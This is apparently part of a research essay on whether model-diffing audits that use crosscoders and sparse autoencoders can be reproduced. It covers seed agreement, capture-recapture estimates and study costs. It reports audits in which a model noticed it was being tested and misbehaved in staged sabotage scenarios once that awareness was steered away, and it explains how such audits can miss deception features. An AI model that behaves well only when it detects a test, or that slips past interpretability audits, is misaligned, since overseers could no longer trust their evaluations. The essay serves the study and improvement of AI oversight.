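A single confirmed difference that is missing from the list refutes this claim, so a second run is a good way to test it. Two runs also give a rough estimate of how many differences both missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and checking how many animals in a second catch are marked. If one run finds 60 confirmed differences, another finds 50, and 30 are in both, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The two runs together have found 80, so about 20 are still missing.

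This method assumes that every difference is equally easy to find. Some are probably much easier to find than others, which makes the overlap between runs larger and the estimate too low. Differences that no run can find don't affect the estimate. The estimate is therefore better evidence that a list is incomplete than that it is complete.

Jiralerspong and Bricken show that a dictionary can lack a latent for something important. They took three directions that steer Llama toward sycophancy, evil or hallucination, all found without a crosscoder, and searched all 131,072 latents of a DFC for the closest match to each. The highest cosine similarities were 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination. A random direction would reach only about 0.07, so the dictionary had related latents, but none came close to the usual matching threshold of 0.7.

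The dictionary still contained the information. When Jiralerspong and Bricken combined the shared latents closest to the sycophancy direction and steered Qwen with the result, Qwen became sycophantic in much the same way as Llama. So if fine-tuning made a model more sycophantic, the change might be spread over several latents, and a list of individual latents might have no entry that a reader would recognize as sycophancy. This could happen in every run, so agreement between seeds would not be evidence that the list is complete.

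### "We found no worrying change"

A report that one run found no worrying change can be true, but it doesn't show that there is no such change. Several political features in the Llama and Qwen comparison appeared in two of three seeds. If each run has a 2/3 chance of finding a worrying feature, a single run will miss it a third of the time. The chance that three independent runs all miss it is (1/3)³ = 1/27, or about 4%.

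This is a large improvement for an auditor. If she initially thinks there is a 30% chance of such a change, her estimate falls to 12.5% after one run that finds nothing and to 1.6% after three.

The 4% figure is optimistic, though, because the two-thirds rate behind it is probably too high. Topics from the first seed reappeared in the other two only a third of the time. At that rate, three runs would miss a feature 30% of the time, and getting below 5% would take eight runs. Features also differ in how easy they are to find. If half of them appear in every run and the other half in a third of runs, the average rate is still two thirds, but three runs miss about 15% of the features on average.

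More runs don't help with errors in the steps after training, such as the language-model filter that Jiralerspong and Bricken used. Suppose such a filter has a one in four chance of rejecting a certain worrying feature, and would make the same decision every time. Three runs would then miss the feature about 28% of the time, almost entirely because of the filter. Auditors could reduce this risk by changing the filter's instructions between runs, or by adding behavioral tests, which don't depend on the dictionary or its descriptions.

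#### Pooling runs or requiring agreement

A researcher with several runs can keep every difference that appears in at least one run, or only those on which the runs agree.

In an invented example, fine-tuning made 30 real changes, and each run has a 2/3 chance of finding each one. Each run also lists 40 false differences. The table shows the average results in two cases. In the first, all 40 arise by chance, from 400 possible errors that each occur in a tenth of runs. In the second, 20 of the 40 come from the training objective and recur in every run.

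| Differences kept | Real changes, out of 30 | False, if all arise by chance | False, if half recur every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those in a single run | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Those in at least one of three runs | 29 | 108 | 74 |
| Those in at least two of three runs | 22 | 11 | 26 |
| Those in all three runs | 9 | 0.4 | 20 |

Pooling three runs finds nine more real changes than a single run, but also up to 68 more false ones. Counting only changes that appear in at least two of the three runs finds more real changes and fewer false ones than a single run, because real changes appear more than half the time and chance errors much less than half the time. For features that are hard to find, though, this rule is less likely than a single run to include a real change. A change with a one-third chance of appearing in each run would meet the rule only 26% of the time.

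The last column shows that agreement across runs can be a weak test. If half of the false differences recur in every run, the differences found in all three runs include more false ones than real ones. Complete Shrinkage in L1 crosscoders could cause these recurring errors. Training a crosscoder design with different biases would help more than training the same design with another seed.

The right rule for combining runs also depends on the claim. Someone claiming that fine-tuning changed a particular feature should require the runs to agree on that change. An auditor looking for dangers should pool the differences from all runs, provided she has the resources to check them. Pooling fits Jiralerspong and Bricken's advice to screen first and verify afterwards. Verification can remove false differences from the pooled list, but it can't recover a change that didn't appear in any run.

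### "This direction controls the new behavior"

A failed seed test does the least to weaken the claim that a vector affects a model's behavior. If subtracting a vector stops a model from giving harmful advice, it will still do so after another crosscoder fails to recover that vector. Someone who only wants to suppress the behavior needs the vector and not the crosscoder, so reproducibility hardly matters to them.

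Steering shows only that a direction has an effect. Some people might argue that if a latent changes behavior in the expected way, it doesn't matter how often retraining would find it again, but the other claims need more evidence than steering provides.

It doesn't show that the direction is unique. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which describes the safety tests the company ran before releasing that model in 2025, contains an example. The model often identified scenarios as tests in its responses. Anthropic's researchers collected 14 directions that might represent this awareness, ten from a sparse autoencoder and four from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one that calls a scenario fictional and one that calls it real. They then steered the model away from each direction in 100 staged scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior.

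Steering away from any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing significantly less often, so the fact that one of them works is no reason to think it is the one the model normally relies on. Without steering, the model misbehaved in none of the 100 scenarios. Steering away from the most effective directions raised that rate to 8 or 9%, but some of the others left it at zero.

The experiment also shows why steering needs a control. When the researchers steered with ten random latents at the same strength, the model also mentioned testing less often, though the effect was smaller. Without this comparison, they could have mistaken a random latent for a discovery. None of the random latents caused misbehavior, so the misbehavior is harder to explain as a general effect of disturbing the model. Results also depend on the steering strength, which Anthropic's researchers adjusted by hand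 to get a large effect without incoherent output. They write that the field needs more systematic methods for this.

Steering also can't establish that fine-tuning created a direction. Kassem and colleagues' baking latent made the base model agree with false advice, which showed that the base model could already respond to the direction. If steering had failed, the reason might have been either that fine-tuning created the direction or that it changed the later layers that respond to it.

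Steering also cannot show that a list is complete, because a researcher can only steer with directions she already has. Kassem and colleagues tested three latents for each model. If another latent had controlled a second unwanted behavior, even perfect results for those three would not have shown it.

### Have published audits repeated their runs?

Jiralerspong and Bricken cite the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit as a success for model diffing, but the audit did not use a crosscoder. Anthropic trained a single sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one snapshot of the model, saved partway through the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers checked that the autoencoder also reconstructed other snapshots well. They then ran it on an early snapshot and the final model, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation changed.

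This method avoids some of the problems of crosscoders. It doesn't compare decoder lengths, so it needs no cut-off for calling a latent model-specific, and it can't split a concept into mirror latents for the two snapshots. But it could miss a concept that emerged after the snapshot used to train the autoencoder, because the dictionary might have no latent for it.

The audit reports no second autoencoder, but it does repeat the comparison on different texts. A latent for fake or suspicious content was among the five that increased most on each of the four sets of misalignment tests. This is evidence that the change was not specific to one set of prompts, but all four results depend on the same dictionary. Some of its latents have index numbers above one million, so the dictionary is far larger than those in published seed tests. In those smaller experiments, larger dictionaries had lower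 match rates, so there is no reason to assume that a second autoencoder would contain the same latents.

The researchers also repeated their steering experiments and got varying results. Steering the model away from awareness of being tested raised misbehavior from zero to a few percent on a set of tests about sabotaging research, but had no such effect on tests about financial crimes. An earlier snapshot of the model was more sensitive to steering than the final one.

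The audit's main positive finding would probably survive the loss of any single latent. The researchers concluded that awareness of being tested had grown during training, and part of their evidence doesn't involve the autoencoder. The final model said more often than earlier versions that it was being tested. A method called logit diff amplification pointed the same way. For each possible next token, it starts from the final model's score and adds a multiple of the difference between that score and an earlier model's:

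amplified score = final + α (final − earlier)

Setting α = 0 gives the final model, and larger values exaggerate whatever has changed. Amplifying the changes made the model mention testing even more often.

The negative finding is more vulnerable to instability. Anthropic reports that no features related to deception or secrecy appeared among the changes, and describes the experiments as "far from airtight". That caution is justified because the finding rests on one dictionary and its top-ranked latents. A deception latent could be missing from the dictionary, or ranked too low for anyone to notice.

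The Claude Opus 4.5 system card describes much the same approach. Anthropic again used autoencoder latents and manually inspected the ten that had increased most between snapshots. The researchers also tracked selected latents for deception and awareness of testing, and saw no substantial increase. This section of the system card doesn't mention repeating the analysis with another autoencoder either.

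So the seed tests of single-model autoencoders are more relevant to both audits than the instability of crosscoders, which does not bear directly on either. The tests suggest that a second dictionary would strengthen both audits, especially their null results.

### What a study should report

A study that makes claims about fine-tuning could train 12 crosscoders, with three seeds for each combination of two dictionary sizes and two designs. The seeds should change both the initial weights and the order of the data. The two designs should have different biases, as L1 and BatchTopK do.

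Researchers should choose a cut-off for Latent Scaling before counting latents and apply it to every run. Publishing the counts at slightly stricter and slightly looser cut-offs would show how much they depend on that choice. For each latent they discuss, researchers should also report how many runs contain a counterpart, how similar the counterparts are in direction and activation, and whether they have the same label.

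As a control, the study should also report a match rate for shared latents, ideally ones that activate about as often as the model-specific latents.

The study also needs an estimate of how many differences a crosscoder finds when fine-tuning has taught the two models the same thing. One way to get it is to fine-tune the base model twice on the same data, in a different order each time, and compare the two results. This is a better control than comparing two copies of one model, which is too easy a test for most designs because the activations are identical. Any differences between the two fine-tuned models would come from chance variation in training, not from the content of the data. If this control had 20 model-specific latents and the main comparison had 134, perhaps 15% of the 134 would also be due to chance. Outsiders usually can't repeat a company's fine-tuning, but they could compare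 two neighboring checkpoints where a developer has published them.

Jiralerspong and Bricken give figures that allow a rough estimate of the cost. Each of their crosscoders took about 24 hours to train on one H100, a high-end Nvidia processor for AI. Collecting the activations for a pair of models took another 24 hours on three H100s. With one control crosscoder for each combination of size and design, the full set would cost:

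| Step | Amount | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoders for the main comparison | 12 | 288 |
| Crosscoders for the control | 4 | 96 |
| Collecting activations | 2 pairs of models | 144 |
| Total | | 528 |

On eight processors, this would take just under three days. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, it would cost about $1,600, not counting the second round of fine-tuning. The estimate applies to models with about 8 billion parameters, dictionaries of 131,072 latents and 100 million pairs of activations. Training on four times as much text would take roughly 2,100 processor-hours in total, and the largest commercial models would cost far more.

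These figures leave out the language-model queries needed to describe the latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken needed about four per latent, so describing every latent in 16 dictionaries of that size would take about 8 million. However, matching latents across runs requires only their vectors and activations, so a study could match them first and then describe only the model-specific ones. For a crosscoder with 134 chat-only latents, that would take about 500 queries.

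A smaller study could still do much better than a single run. One crosscoder takes 96 hours, but 72 of those are spent collecting activations that every later run can reuse. Two more seeds would add 48 hours, so three runs would take 144 hours, one and a half times as many as one run.
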